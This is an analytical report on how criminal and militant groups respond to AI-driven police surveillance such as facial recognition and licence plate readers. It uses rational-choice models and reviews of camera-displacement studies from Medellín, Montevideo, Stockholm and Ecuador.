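# How criminal and militant groups adapt to AI surveillance, and what that means for AI misuse

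## AI surveillance and the ways a group can respond to it

In AI surveillance, software rather than a human watcher identifies, tracks or links people, vehicles or transactions. Police forces use it to find wanted people and stolen cars, and intelligence services and militaries use it to find enemies. Some of the people they are looking for give up, some go where nobody is watching, some hide better, and a few attack the monitoring itself. Criminologists have studied these responses for decades, mostly around ordinary cameras, locks and patrols. More recently, criminal and militant groups have become able to get AI themselves, and monitoring has come to depend on phone networks, power supplies and cameras that people can break.

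### What AI adds to older monitoring

If a city has ten thousand cameras and forty people watching the screens, nobody sees most of the footage. Software can check footage without a person watching it, by matching faces and number plates to names. Live facial recognition compares the faces passing a camera with a watchlist in real time. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that London's cameras have mostly been mounted on vans, and that the watchlist holds wanted offenders and people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders. When the software reports a match, officers nearby decide what to do. An automated licence plate reader photographs every passing plate and checks it against a list of wanted vehicles. Networked readers can also reconstruct where a car has been over days or weeks.

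Tools for searching old footage have changed more recently. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026) describes older video tools that offered a few dozen preset searches, and newer ones that accept a typed description, such as two men handing over a bag or a vehicle that has driven past the same spot several times. The earliest reported working version dates from about 2023. A co-founder of Airis, which sells such a system, says that work that took days now takes minutes. The company has an interest in making that claim, but the direction of change is hard to dispute. Commenting on the same reporting in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier says that AI enables mass spying in the way that computers and networks enabled mass surveillance.

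Surveillance can also link separate records. A hotel booking, a card payment and a phone's position may each mean little alone, but together they can place a person at a meeting. The FBI calls this ubiquitous technical surveillance, the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or locations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) lists the five kinds of data involved: visual and physical, electronic signals, financial, travel and online. The audit treats this surveillance as a threat to the FBI's own agents and informants, since the groups they investigate can use it too.

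In February 2026, Israeli intelligence reportedly used search and linking together in an operation against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It collected footage from Tehran's traffic cameras, used AI to find patterns in the behaviour of officials' bodyguards, and added information from human sources. This helped it work out where and when Khamenei would meet his closest aides, and the strike that followed killed him.

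Phone-location analysis is usually simpler. In a geofence search, police draw a boundary around a crime scene, pick a time window and ask a company which phones were inside. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes one such search after a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union. Police asked Google about phones within 150 metres, and Google supplied increasingly detailed data on a shrinking group of users, ending with three names. This doesn't require a sophisticated model, but it counts as AI surveillance in the broad sense used here because software does the linking. The category is so wide that a thief who has learned to cope with a plate reader may not know how to cope with a system that can search a whole city's video for odd behaviour.

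### How far it has spread

License plate readers are the best-counted form of AI surveillance. An article in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, reports that the company Flock Safety has readers in more than 6,000 American communities. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, puts the number of Flock cameras in the US at more than 100,000. Flock and its competitors do not publish camera locations, so the counts come from volunteers. One volunteer map showed 133,607 readers of all makes in August 2026, about 82% of them Flock's, and SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) suggests this is an undercount. The digital-rights group EFF obtained records of more than 12 million police searches by more than 3,900 agencies.

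Live facial recognition is growing quickly in Britain. The Metropolitan Police reports that it made 962 arrests in London using the technology between September 2024 and September 2025 (*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). The government has put £11 million into tripling the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales. The Home Office also promises a law specifically on facial recognition and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

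The danger this surveillance poses to any one offender can vary widely. During a six-month pilot in the London borough of Croydon, with cameras on lampposts and similar fixtures, more than 470,000 people passed and police made 173 arrests, or roughly one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests (Statewatch, 2026, citing The Guardian), or about one for every 19,000 scans. A trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and led directly to no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The arrest rate depends on who is on the watchlist and whether those people walk past. If offenders respond to the risk they perceive, they may respond very differently to what looks like the same technology.

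Phone tracking operates on a larger scale, and the public knows less about it. Webloc is a product that tracks phones through data from apps and online advertising. According to *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, it gives customers records from up to 500 million devices, going back as far as three years. Those customers include Hungarian domestic intelligence, the US military, the US immigration agency ICE and several American police departments. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held that police carry out a search under the Constitution when they get a phone user's location history from a technology company, so they will normally need a valid warrant. Google has stopped keeping that history on its own servers, but many other apps still collect it.

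### Nine responses

Suppose a town puts license plate readers on its main roads, and a ring that steals cars there finds out. The ring has nine broad options, as do groups under other kinds of surveillance. Examples below that cite no source are imaginary.

- It can stop. Car thefts fell by about 11% relative to comparison areas after police switched on plate readers, in the study that City Journal describes, and some of that may be thieves giving up.
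- It can move, and steal cars in the next town, which has no readers.
- It can change the time. The Croydon cameras ran only when officers were present, so a wanted man might simply go shopping on another day.
- It can change the target, leaving cars alone and taking tools from building sites.
- It can change the method. The ring might rent cars under false names and never bring them back.
- It can hide. Hamas and Hezbollah have used handwritten messages and old analogue phone lines, as The Irish Times reports.
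- It can take over the monitoring system, as a hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel did in 2018 with Mexico City's cameras, by the FBI's account.
- It can attack the system, for instance by cutting down the pole that holds the camera.
- It can escalate, which means shifting to more harmful acts in response to pressure. The same cartel used what its hacker learned to intimidate potential informants and in some instances kill them, an FBI case agent told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

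Criminologists call several of these responses displacement, meaning a change in the place, time, target, method or type of an offence caused by a measure against it. Hiding and taking over the system are forms of counter-surveillance, which is anything a group does to avoid, detect, mislead or take over the monitoring directed at it. The responses overlap in practice. For example, a street robber who switches to online fraud changes target, method and type of offence at once.

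Sometimes a measure instead reduces crime beyond the places or offences it was aimed at, which is called diffusion of benefits. For example, if the thieves don't know exactly where the readers are, they may stay out of the next town as well, reducing theft there too.

Displacement can also be partial. If a measure blocks 100 thefts and 40 of them happen somewhere else instead, there are still 60 fewer. But counting offences can mislead when the replacement is worse than the original. If one theft ring in forty takes up armed robbery or brings down a phone network, that could cancel the gain. So a finding that displacement is usually small would not by itself show whether surveillance makes serious harm more likely.

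### Who is responding

Which of these responses a group picks depends a good deal on what it wants. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a window regularly left open, which might prompt a burglary that a visibly secure house would have deterred. The paper draws on situational crime prevention, which treats offenders as rational actors who respond to their immediate surroundings, including how much effort and risk a crime seems to involve. An opportunistic offender who stole only because it was easy may well give up when it gets harder.

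A profit-seeking criminal organization has more to lose by stopping. It has income to protect, people to pay and perhaps debts to settle, and it can buy skills it lacks. The cartel didn't need to train a hacker, because it could hire one. But it should also care about cost, and an expensive or noisy response has to be worth the money and attention. Moving, hiding and changing method therefore look more attractive than blowing things up.

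Militant groups want a political result, and money is mostly a means to it. They may accept losses that would deter a business, and they may care about a particular target more than a thief cares about a particular car. A shoplifter recognised by a camera faces arrest, but a Hamas commander who is found faces an air strike, which is a strong reason to put up with slow handwritten messages. Militant groups may also value an attack for its publicity, even if it achieves nothing else.

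These groups overlap: some militants sell drugs, and some gang members steal on impulse. Still, evidence about one kind of group is weak evidence about another, and researchers have measured the effects of surveillance far more often on offences like car theft than on militant activity.

### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that surveillance shifts groups toward AI misuse, the deliberate use of AI systems to commit or support crime or political violence. Cameras could make street crime riskier and push a gang into fraud, where AI helps, or a group could want AI for counter-surveillance. Iran hacked security cameras in Israel but made limited use of them because it could not process the stream of images, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper. A militant group with the same problem would have an obvious reason to want better software.

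If surveillance pushes groups towards AI misuse, that misuse should grow sooner or faster among heavily watched groups than among similar groups under lighter surveillance. Messages or testimony in which members give monitoring as their reason would strongly support this. Equal growth in places with little surveillance would count against it, and so would groups that respond to monitoring by using less technology. A rise in AI misuse alongside police use of AI shows very little, because AI has become better and cheaper for everybody during the same years in which police have bought more of it.

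The other hypothesis is that surveillance shifts groups toward infrastructure attacks, meaning physical or digital damage to shared systems such as phone networks, power supply or camera networks. Attacks would support this hypothesis if they began after the monitoring did, hit the parts that do the monitoring, and came from groups that named the monitoring as their reason. Attacks with another motive, such as extortion or punishing a government, would count against it. So would groups leaving a network intact because they need it themselves, for example to watch a city through its cameras.

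AI misuse and infrastructure attacks could keep rising for unrelated reasons even if both hypotheses are false, so a rise alone would not confirm either hypothesis. Testing them requires knowing whether misuse or attacks are more common than they would have been without the surveillance, which nobody can observe directly.

### How researchers estimate what would have happened

The plate-reader study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that got a measure with the change in places that didn't. For example, two towns might each have 100 car thefts a year. Town A installs readers and its thefts fall to 90, while Town B installs none and its thefts rise to 101. A's change is minus 10 and B's is plus 1, so the estimated effect is minus 11. The actual study compared 216 police agencies that had installed readers with about 1,800 comparison agencies.

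The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the license plate readers, but that assumption can fail. In the same study, the share of vehicle thefts that police solved began rising in the months before the recorded switch-on date, and the researchers think departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft.

Displacement causes a problem that is harder to notice. If readers prevent no thefts but push five from Town A to Town B, leaving A with 95 and B with 105, the method would give an effect of minus 10, although the total is still 200. With 1,800 comparison agencies, a few displaced thefts would barely change the average, but the estimate would still include them as prevented thefts. Finding them requires looking at the neighbouring towns separately.

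An interrupted time series needs only one place, provided there are many measurements before and after the change. The researcher fits the earlier trend, extends it past the date of the change and checks whether the actual numbers depart from it. Anything else that happened at the same time can distort the result. The Metropolitan Police's claim of a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon pilot area is weaker evidence, because it compares the pilot with the previous year and so cannot separate the cameras' effect from a decline that was already under way. Officers also accompanied the cameras, and their presence alone may deter people.

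In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies on a question using search rules fixed in advance, so that they can't choose only the studies they prefer. They often combine the results into one average. A systematic review guards against relying on a single study whose result was due to chance. But it can only cover studies that exist, and a review of ordinary security cameras provides limited evidence about facial recognition software.

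Often the only evidence about cartels and militant groups comes from individual cases, documented in court records, interviews, audits and journalism. A good case can show that something is possible and why the people involved did it, which statistics rarely do. The hacker in Mexico City is one example, though the story reached the FBI through an individual connected to the cartel. Cases can't show how common something is, because court files record groups whose methods failed, and those that hid successfully may leave no record at all.

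## What theories of rational choice predict about adaptation

Rational-choice theories assume that people compare their options and choose the one they expect to serve their aims best. Economists have applied this assumption to burglars, drug traffickers and terrorist groups for more than half a century. It leads to definite predictions about, for example, how risky a crime has to become before a gang gives it up and what the gang will do next, but these predictions depend heavily on the numbers used to make them.

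### When a crime is worth the risk

Most of this work goes back to an essay first published in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) proposed that a person commits an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources in any other way. In this theory, offenders don't need unusual motives, and they differ from other people only in what they stand to gain and lose.

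Becker wrote the value of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is what the offence brings in, f is the punishment converted into money, and p is the chance of conviction. U stands for utility, meaning how much the offender values a given sum. So the formula averages the outcome with punishment and the outcome without it, according to how likely each is. If the offender values every extra pound equally, and so neither likes nor dislikes risk, it simplifies to Y − pf, the gain minus the chance of punishment times its size. The person offends if that beats their best alternative. A better legal job can therefore deter crime just as a camera can.

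Surveillance mainly raises the chance of punishment. For a risk-neutral offender, tripling that chance deters as much as tripling the punishment. The chance matters more to offenders who like risk, and the size of the punishment matters more to those who dislike it. Becker cited two early studies of seven serious crimes, based on state-level American data, in which the chance usually had the larger effect. This is thin evidence about how any one offender thinks, but if the finding is right, cameras have an advantage over longer sentences as a deterrent.

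Even given this condition, it's hard to predict how cameras affect the total amount of crime. *Police video surveillance and crime* (Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez, 2025) describes several possible effects. Police who can watch a crime live or use the recording later catch more offenders, which reduces crime. Visible cameras also deter some people and lead others to commit crimes elsewhere. Potential victims who feel safer may leave their cars unlocked. They may also report more of the crimes that happen, so recorded crime could rise even if actual crime did not. Theory alone can't determine which effects are larger.

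### Dividing limited resources

Organized groups usually divide limited money, time and labour among a mix of activities. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler built their account of terrorism on this point. In an interview with the University of Alabama (Bocchino, in *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*), Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses that economize on resources. If one type of attack comes to require more resources, a rational group shifts toward similar types whose requirements have not risen.

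Some invented numbers may help. A militant group has a budget of 100. Attacks of type A cost 10 each and attacks of type B cost 20, and the group plans six of A and two of B. New monitoring then doubles the cost of A to 20, so the old plan would cost 160, which the group can't afford. Two things happen:

- A used to be half the price of B and now costs the same, so B looks better than it did. This is the substitution effect.
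- The same budget buys less than before. This is the resource effect.

The group might settle on two attacks of type A and three of type B. The total number of attacks has then fallen from eight to five, but type B attacks have risen from two to three. If each B attack does five times as much damage as an A attack, total damage has risen slightly, from 16 units to 17, which a count of attacks would not show.

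Suppose instead that the police had left prices alone and seized half the group's budget. The group could then afford three attacks of type A and one of type B. Both types fall because B has not become more attractive relative to A. Enders uses this sort of reasoning to argue, in the same interview, that "defensive policies do little to thwart terrorism" and that taking away weapons, funds and personnel works better. That conclusion is stronger than the model implies, since the purely defensive measure in the example still prevented three attacks out of eight.

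AI surveillance can make one activity riskier or constrain a group as a whole. A plate reader on one road makes that road riskier to use. Software that links phones, payments and journeys makes nearly everything a group does riskier, which is much closer to a cut in its budget. The group would then have fewer alternatives, and the activities that remained attractive would be ones that need few meetings or journeys, such as some kinds of online fraud.

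Methods can also be complements, which rise and fall together. A group might rob banks to pay for bombings, in which case better bank security would reduce both. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found strong evidence of both substitutes and complements in quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, a period that included the arrival of airport metal detectors. AI misuse could also be a complement, since a group might use the profits of AI-assisted fraud to pay for its other activities rather than to replace them.

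The resource effect can even reverse for people who sell illegal goods. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) uses a model of drug trafficking to show that seizures can raise traffickers' profits, and that higher profits fuel violence. If users will pay almost anything for the remaining drugs, the price can rise by more than enough to make up for the lost shipments, whereas a thief gets no offsetting gain when police confiscate his tools.

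### An illustrative example

Suppose a risk-neutral smuggling gang has only enough people to run one operation at a time. In this example, with invented figures, an operation earns 100, the gang loses 400 if caught, and the chance of capture is 0.1, so the expected return is 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 60. Police then install software that tracks vehicles on the gang's usual road. The chance of capture rises to 0.3, and the expected return falls to 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −20.

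The gang could use an unmonitored road, which is slower and earns only 70. It could take up AI-assisted fraud, which earns 50 and carries a small risk, but costs 10 to set up. Or it could spend 45 to disable the sensor and carry on as before.

| Option | Earnings | Chance of capture | Expected cost of capture | Other costs | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual road, before surveillance | 100 | 0.1 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
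| Usual road, under surveillance | 100 | 0.3 | 120 | 0 | −20 |
| Unmonitored road | 70 | 0.1 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| AI-assisted fraud | 50 | 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Disable the sensor, then use the usual road | 100 | 0.1 | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gang moves to the unmonitored road, which is displacement, but the software has still halved its expected return. The gang's alternatives also affect how soon it leaves the old road. If its only other choice were to stop, it would keep using that road until the chance of capture reached 0.25. With another road available, it leaves once the chance passes 0.175.

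Small changes can reorder the list. If police extend the software to the second road and the chance of capture there also rises to 0.3, using that road returns −50 and fraud becomes the best choice. With these numbers, the gang switches roads if police watch only one, but turns to AI misuse if they watch both.

Disabling the sensor looks like a poor choice here because the gang pays 45 for a single trip. If the gang could make two trips before anyone repaired the sensor, the cost per trip would be 22.5 and the return would be 37.5, more than the return from the other road. So sabotage should appeal most to groups that pass the same sensor often, in places where repairs are slow.

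If AI tools improve until fraud earns 95, it returns 95 − 20 − 10 = 65, which is more than smuggling returned before surveillance. The gang then switches to fraud whether or not the police watch the roads. Someone who saw the surveillance software installed, and then saw the gang take up AI-assisted fraud, could easily conclude, wrongly, that the surveillance caused the switch.

With these figures, surveillance changes the decision only if fraud earns between 60 and 90, because below 60 even a watched gang prefers the other road, and above 90 even an unwatched gang prefers fraud. If fraud earnings start at 50 and grow by 10 a year, a watched gang has switched after two years and an unwatched one after five. Surveillance therefore brings the misuse forward by three years and makes no difference after that. Researchers comparing watched and unwatched gangs would see the effect during those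 three years, but in year six they would find both committing fraud and might conclude that surveillance had never mattered.

The prediction also depends on the assumption that the gang can run only one operation at a time. If it had people to spare, it would have added fraud at a return of 20 while the smuggling was still going well, because 20 is better than nothing. Surveillance would then have had no effect on whether it took up fraud.

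### The price of secrecy

The analysis so far treats the gang as a single person. Real groups have leaders who depend on members who may be lazy, greedy or wrong about tactics. In his 2013 book *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro asks whether the tools leaders use to control their members also expose the group to governments. In a review of the book, Marone (2014) describes two trade-offs. As a group becomes more secure, it uses money less efficiently, and its leaders have less control over what members attack.

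An earlier chapter explains how this works for money. Shapiro, in *Terrorist Organizations' Vulnerabilities and Inefficiencies*, starts from the fact that leaders can't easily see what their middlemen do with funds. They have four remedies, and each costs them some security:

- They can audit the middlemen, which requires messages and records that police might find.
- They can pay by results, which requires messages and records as well.
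- They can punish cheats, who may then go to the authorities.
- They can tie members more closely together, so that cheating costs more, but then one arrest exposes more people.

Shapiro quotes a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, complains to a cell in Yemen that its accounts for $22,301 are vague and undated. The complaint was reasonable management, but the email later became evidence. Such disputes seem to be common. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel 2012) reviews 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups and finds serious problems of this sort in 57. Twenty-five mentioned monitoring of members that put the group's security at risk. The real share may be higher, because few memoirists want to write about bookkeeping.

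Criminologists have applied a similar idea to organized crime. Carlo Morselli and co-authors set out the usual version in 2007, contrasting terrorists, who can wait a long time between attacks, with traffickers, who need regular income and so have to keep talking to each other. In *Law Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, Morselli and Petit (2007) followed one drug network as police targeted it intensely. The network became less centralized and the people at its centre changed, but Morselli and Petit suggest that this flexibility may have contributed to its downfall.

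The contrast between terrorists and traffickers may be too neat. Manzi and Calderoni, in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (2026), note that the evidence doesn't consistently support it and that drug groups differ among themselves. They simulated drug-trafficking groups over five years, using details from a police investigation of a Camorra organization in Naples. Efficient groups did better when arrests were light, but groups that had put security first were more likely to survive as arrests became heavier. The model is built on one case, so its precise results shouldn't carry much weight, but the pattern fits the expected trade-off between efficiency and security.

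Heavier AI surveillance should therefore make groups smaller, slower and less communicative, even those that never change their methods. The public would benefit partly because cautious groups would no longer have the capacity to commit some crimes. Police would also find it harder to tell how much crime remained, and could easily mistake a drop in visible connections between offenders for success. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) fitted a model to Dutch police intelligence on criminal networks and found that some interventions reduced those visible connections while criminal activity went up.

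Groups can sometimes escape the trade-off. Between 1976 and 1979, the Provisional IRA reorganized into cells and set up an internal security squad. By Shapiro's account, it became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to new "organizational technology" and thinks such innovations are rare, though Marone wonders whether they are. AI could be another such innovation. A gang that replaces a bookkeeper or translator with an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own computer, has one fewer person to pay who might inform on it. A group under surveillance would therefore have a reason to want AI apart from fraud or hacking.

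### Who is left after the arrests

Because of a selection effect, groups can appear to adapt even if nobody in them changes anything. Suppose there are 100 gangs, half careless and half careful. In a year, police break up 50% of the careless gangs and 10% of the careful ones, leaving 25 careless gangs and 45 careful ones. The careful share has risen from 50% to 64%, so the average gang now looks more skilled.

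Johnson (2009), in *Darwinian Selection in Asymmetric Warfare*, compares adaptation to natural selection, which needs variation between competitors, a way for the worse ones to drop out, and a way for the survivors' traits to spread. Among people, traits can spread within days or even hours, because others can copy a method that works. Johnson argues that weaker sides in a war tend to adapt faster because they lose more people and stay in the fight for longer. In support, he shows that the number of insurgents killed or captured for each American soldier killed in Iraq did not rise between 2003 and 2006. That fits the theory, but it's weak evidence for selection in particular because so many other things affected the war.

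The Institute for Policy Studies opinion piece *What Darwin Could Tell Us About the War on Drugs* takes the idea further and likens drug enforcement to the overuse of antibiotics, with police catching inept traffickers and leaving the efficient ones. Something like this probably happens. But in the example, the total number of gangs also fell from 100 to 70, and the number of careful ones from 50 to 45. The arrests would make things worse only if the survivors expanded, or taught newcomers, enough to outweigh those losses. That's plausible in a drug market, where customers of a broken-up gang look for another supplier, but less obvious for a militant group that has just lost half its members.

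Selection inside a group can have the opposite effect. The most committed members volunteer for the most dangerous jobs, so they are the first to die or go to prison. In his chapter on terrorist finance, Shapiro found that of 33 financiers and logisticians whom governments removed from al-Qaeda and related groups between 2001 and 2003, only one had been killed. About 40% of captured local operational leaders received life imprisonment or a death sentence, compared with 8% of support staff. Over time, a group under pressure may end up with members who are more cautious and more interested in money, and a militant group could drift toward crime for profit.

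Selection also makes a rise in AI misuse harder to interpret. If more capable gangs are more likely both to use AI and to survive surveillance, the share of gangs using AI will rise even if surveillance prompts no gang to adopt AI.

### Habit, skill, ideology and bad information

People often keep doing what they have always done. In November 1986 French police seized a large store of documents belonging to the Basque separatist group ETA and used them in a series of damaging raids. A year later they captured an ETA leader carrying a chart of the group's structure. This may have been habit, though Shapiro and Siegel argue that such paperwork is useful because leaders may die or go to prison and their successors need to know who is reliable. Either way, groups may respond more slowly than a simple model implies, so a study that stops six months after the cameras go up could miss much of the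 displacement. If groups never break their habits, they will change mainly through arrests rather than choices, and the selection effect becomes more important.

Limited skill reduces a group's options. Few people are willing to join a terrorist group, as Shapiro and Siegel point out, and recruiting is risky, so a group can't simply recruit people with the skills it lacks. If nobody in the smuggling gang can run a fraud, and finding someone raises the set-up cost from 10 to 60, fraud returns −30 and the gang rules it out. The gang will instead do something close to what it already knows, such as driving down another road. As AI tools get easier to use, this limit weakens for watched and unwatched gangs alike. Lack of skill therefore makes surveillance-driven AI misuse less likely at first, but as the limit weakens, that misuse becomes harder to distinguish from other AI misuse.

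Rational-choice models of terrorism can include ideology, though it is often the first objection people raise to them. Becker counted psychic income as part of the gain from an offence, and in Shapiro's model each member puts some weight on political impact and the rest on money. Suppose the operation in the example were an attack on a particular target, and the group valued hitting that target at an extra 60. Going ahead under surveillance would then return 40 instead of −20, more than the 30 from moving elsewhere. Ideological groups should therefore be harder to displace from the targets they care most about.

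Surveillance may also make people angrier. Gaibulloev and Sandler's survey of terrorism research, *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, finds that many counterterrorism policies backfire, partly because attacks shift elsewhere and partly because of backlash. In Becker's terms, backlash raises the gain from an attack while surveillance raises the risk. If the backlash were strong enough, more surveillance would lead to more attacks, including attacks on the cameras.

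Anyone can explain any behaviour afterwards by assuming a large enough psychic payoff. If a group attacks a camera despite heavy losses, for example, an analyst can say that it must have valued the attack more than what it lost. To make a useful prediction, the analyst has to infer the payoff from evidence that existed before the attack, such as what the group had published or which targets it had chosen.

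Becker's theory doesn't require offenders to know the risk perfectly, but its predictions change a good deal when they don't. If the smugglers still believe that their chance of capture is 0.1 after it has risen to 0.3, they expect a return of 60 and keep using the same road. Surveillance then works by catching them, and there is no displacement until enough of them have been caught for the others to notice. If they believe the chance is 0.3 on every road when the police watch only one, they expect a return of −50 on the other road too. Crime could then fall on both roads, or the gang could move straight into fraud even though the other road is unwatched.

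## What camera and plate-reader studies show about displacement

Criminologists have looked for displacement many times, mostly after a city installed ordinary security cameras. They have usually found that crime near the cameras falls modestly and that little of it reappears close by. But two economists studying Ecuador looked further from the cameras than most researchers do and found that crime had risen there. Their result is the best reason to doubt that displacement is small.

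### Reviews of earlier studies

The largest review of camera studies, which Eric Piza and co-authors published in 2019, covers 76 evaluations, most of them British or American, from four decades. Researchers usually test for displacement by comparing an area with cameras, a buffer around it, and a similar area further away. If crime rises in the buffer relative to the distant area, some of it has probably moved there, whereas if it falls in the buffer too, the benefits have probably spread. *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that six of 50 studies in the review found displacement and 15 found that the benefits had spread.

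The review measures the effect of the cameras themselves as a ratio, which averaged about 1.14 across all crimes. An area with cameras would have that ratio if its crimes fell from 100 one year to 88 the next while a comparison area stayed at 100, since 100 divided by 88 is about 1.14. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) uses a slightly different calculation to convert the same ratio into a fall of 10.1%.

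The ratio was 1.59 in car parks but only 1.05 for violent crime, an effect that could easily be chance. Cameras watched live had a ratio of 1.17, and cameras that only recorded had 1.02, close to no effect. If live watching is what deters crime, software that checks every feed should deter more than older cameras did, provided officers are free to respond.

Many cities added lighting, guards or signs along with cameras. The 36 evaluations of cameras alone gave a ratio of 1.08, which narrowly missed statistical significance, so chance could plausibly explain it. Gaffney and colleagues also rate the review as low quality on a standard checklist, partly because it did not assess each study's risk of bias.

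A stricter review, by Alexandrie in 2017, included only randomized and natural experiments, seven in total. In a natural experiment, something unrelated to crime determines who gets a camera first. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's summary, crime fell by 24% to 28% on public streets and in city subway stations, and most of the studies found neither displacement nor diffusion. There was no effect in parking facilities, whereas the larger review found its strongest effect in car parks. Seven studies across five kinds of place are too few to resolve this disagreement.

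Buffers in camera studies often cover only a few streets, so the studies could miss offenders who moved further away. Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, reviewed 43 studies of measures in areas larger than a crime hot spot. Displacement was uncommon there too, and the 20 studies they could combine showed no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall. This gives some reassurance that offenders don't often make longer moves, but the review covers crime control in general, not cameras specifically.

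CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that 38 of 69 studies that tested for displacement after some measure against crime found signs of it. That is 55%, compared with 12% in the camera review. The gap is partly because CREST counted any indication of any type of displacement, after measures as varied as locks, street lighting and patrols. Crime moved to a new place in 28 of the studies. Half of those 28 involved surveillance, mostly by police officers on patrol.

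CREST also found signs of diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that tested for it, and concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is less reliable than it looks. Researchers who measure crime in a buffer can see it fall as well as rise, so many more than 33 of these studies could probably have reported diffusion. If researchers tend to mention diffusion only when they find it, 30 out of 33 overstates how often it occurs.

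Other types of displacement hardly appear in the CREST review. One study found that burglars switched from homes to businesses after residents marked their property, and two found a change in the type of crime. Such changes may be rare, but they are also harder to detect than a change of location. Police theft records can show that a thief has moved one street over, but they won't include his new crimes if he takes up online fraud.

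### Medellín, Montevideo and Stockholm

The better individual evaluations are more useful than counts of studies, which don't show how much crime moved. In early 2013, officials in Medellín, Colombia, chose 587 places for new cameras without ranking them. They had installed 448 by April 2015, in an order that depended largely on permits, power and internet connections. The places still waiting for a camera therefore make a good comparison group.

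Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, found that reported crime fell by 19% within 120 metres of a new camera, about as far as operators could see clearly. Property crime fell by 17% and violent crime by 26%. The city hired no extra operators, so each went from handling about 32 cameras to about 69, and arrests near the cameras did not rise. Offenders seem to have reacted to the sight of a camera even though the chance of arrest had barely changed.

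Total crime did not change significantly between 120 and 300 metres from a camera. Gómez and colleagues treat this result cautiously because displaced crime is hard to detect once it spreads out. If two crimes a month move from one block to the eight blocks around it, each of those blocks gains an average of only a quarter of a crime a month.

A rough calculation from the study's published figures shows how uncertain the result is. Around an isolated camera, the ring from 120 to 300 metres has about five times the area of the circle inside it. The margin of error is wide enough that about two-thirds of the prevented crimes could have moved into the ring, or that the diffusion of benefits could have been larger than the direct effect. The study therefore rules out complete displacement into the next few streets, but not substantial partial displacement.

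In Montevideo, Uruguay, police watch the cameras continuously and send patrols when they see something. Munyo and Rossi, in *Police-monitored cameras and crime*, estimate that crime fell by about 20% on the monitored streets, with no significant displacement. Assault and domestic violence, which happen more often indoors, did not change. This makes it more likely that the street monitoring caused the fall, although the study can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of the police response.

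In Stockholm, by contrast, some crime did move. The transit authority put cameras in all of its subway stations between 2006 and 2008, with signs announcing them. In *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, Priks found that crime fell by about 25% at city-centre stations and that about 15% of the deterred crimes moved to the area just outside. He estimated that the cameras deterred about 575 crimes a year, of which 75 moved nearby.

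The Stockholm cameras mainly affected people who plan their crimes. Pickpocketing fell by 20% and robbery by 60%, while assaults and drug offences did not change. Rational-choice theory predicts this pattern, since a professional pickpocket is more likely to look out for cameras than a drunk man in a fight. Organized gangs of pickpockets worked the central stations, so this is also one of the few camera studies with evidence on organized offenders. But Priks used only police reports that mentioned a subway station, so if a gang had moved to a department store across town, its thefts would have been missing from his data and counted as prevented.

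### Ecuador's distance bands

Ecuador began installing police cameras across the country in 2012 and had 4,730 by August 2019. Each could see up to 300 metres. Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez divided the surrounding land into blocks of 100 by 100 metres and sorted the blocks by distance from the nearest camera. They then compared the change in reported property crime in each distance band with the change in blocks more than 500 metres from any camera. These are the results in their draft of September 2025:

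| Distance from camera | Crimes per block per month before | Change per block per month | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block with the camera | 0.0927 | −0.0305 | −33% |
| Up to 100 m | 0.0476 | −0.0129 | −27% |
| 100–200 m | 0.0276 | −0.0042 | −15% |
| 200–300 m | 0.0175 | −0.0008 | −4% |
| 300–400 m | 0.0112 | +0.0012 | +10% |
| 400–500 m | 0.0072 | +0.0022 | +31% |

Crime fell most near the cameras, barely fell at the edge of their view, and rose just beyond it. Displacement would produce this pattern, but a general decline in crime would not. A single average for the whole area within 500 metres would have shown only a fall.

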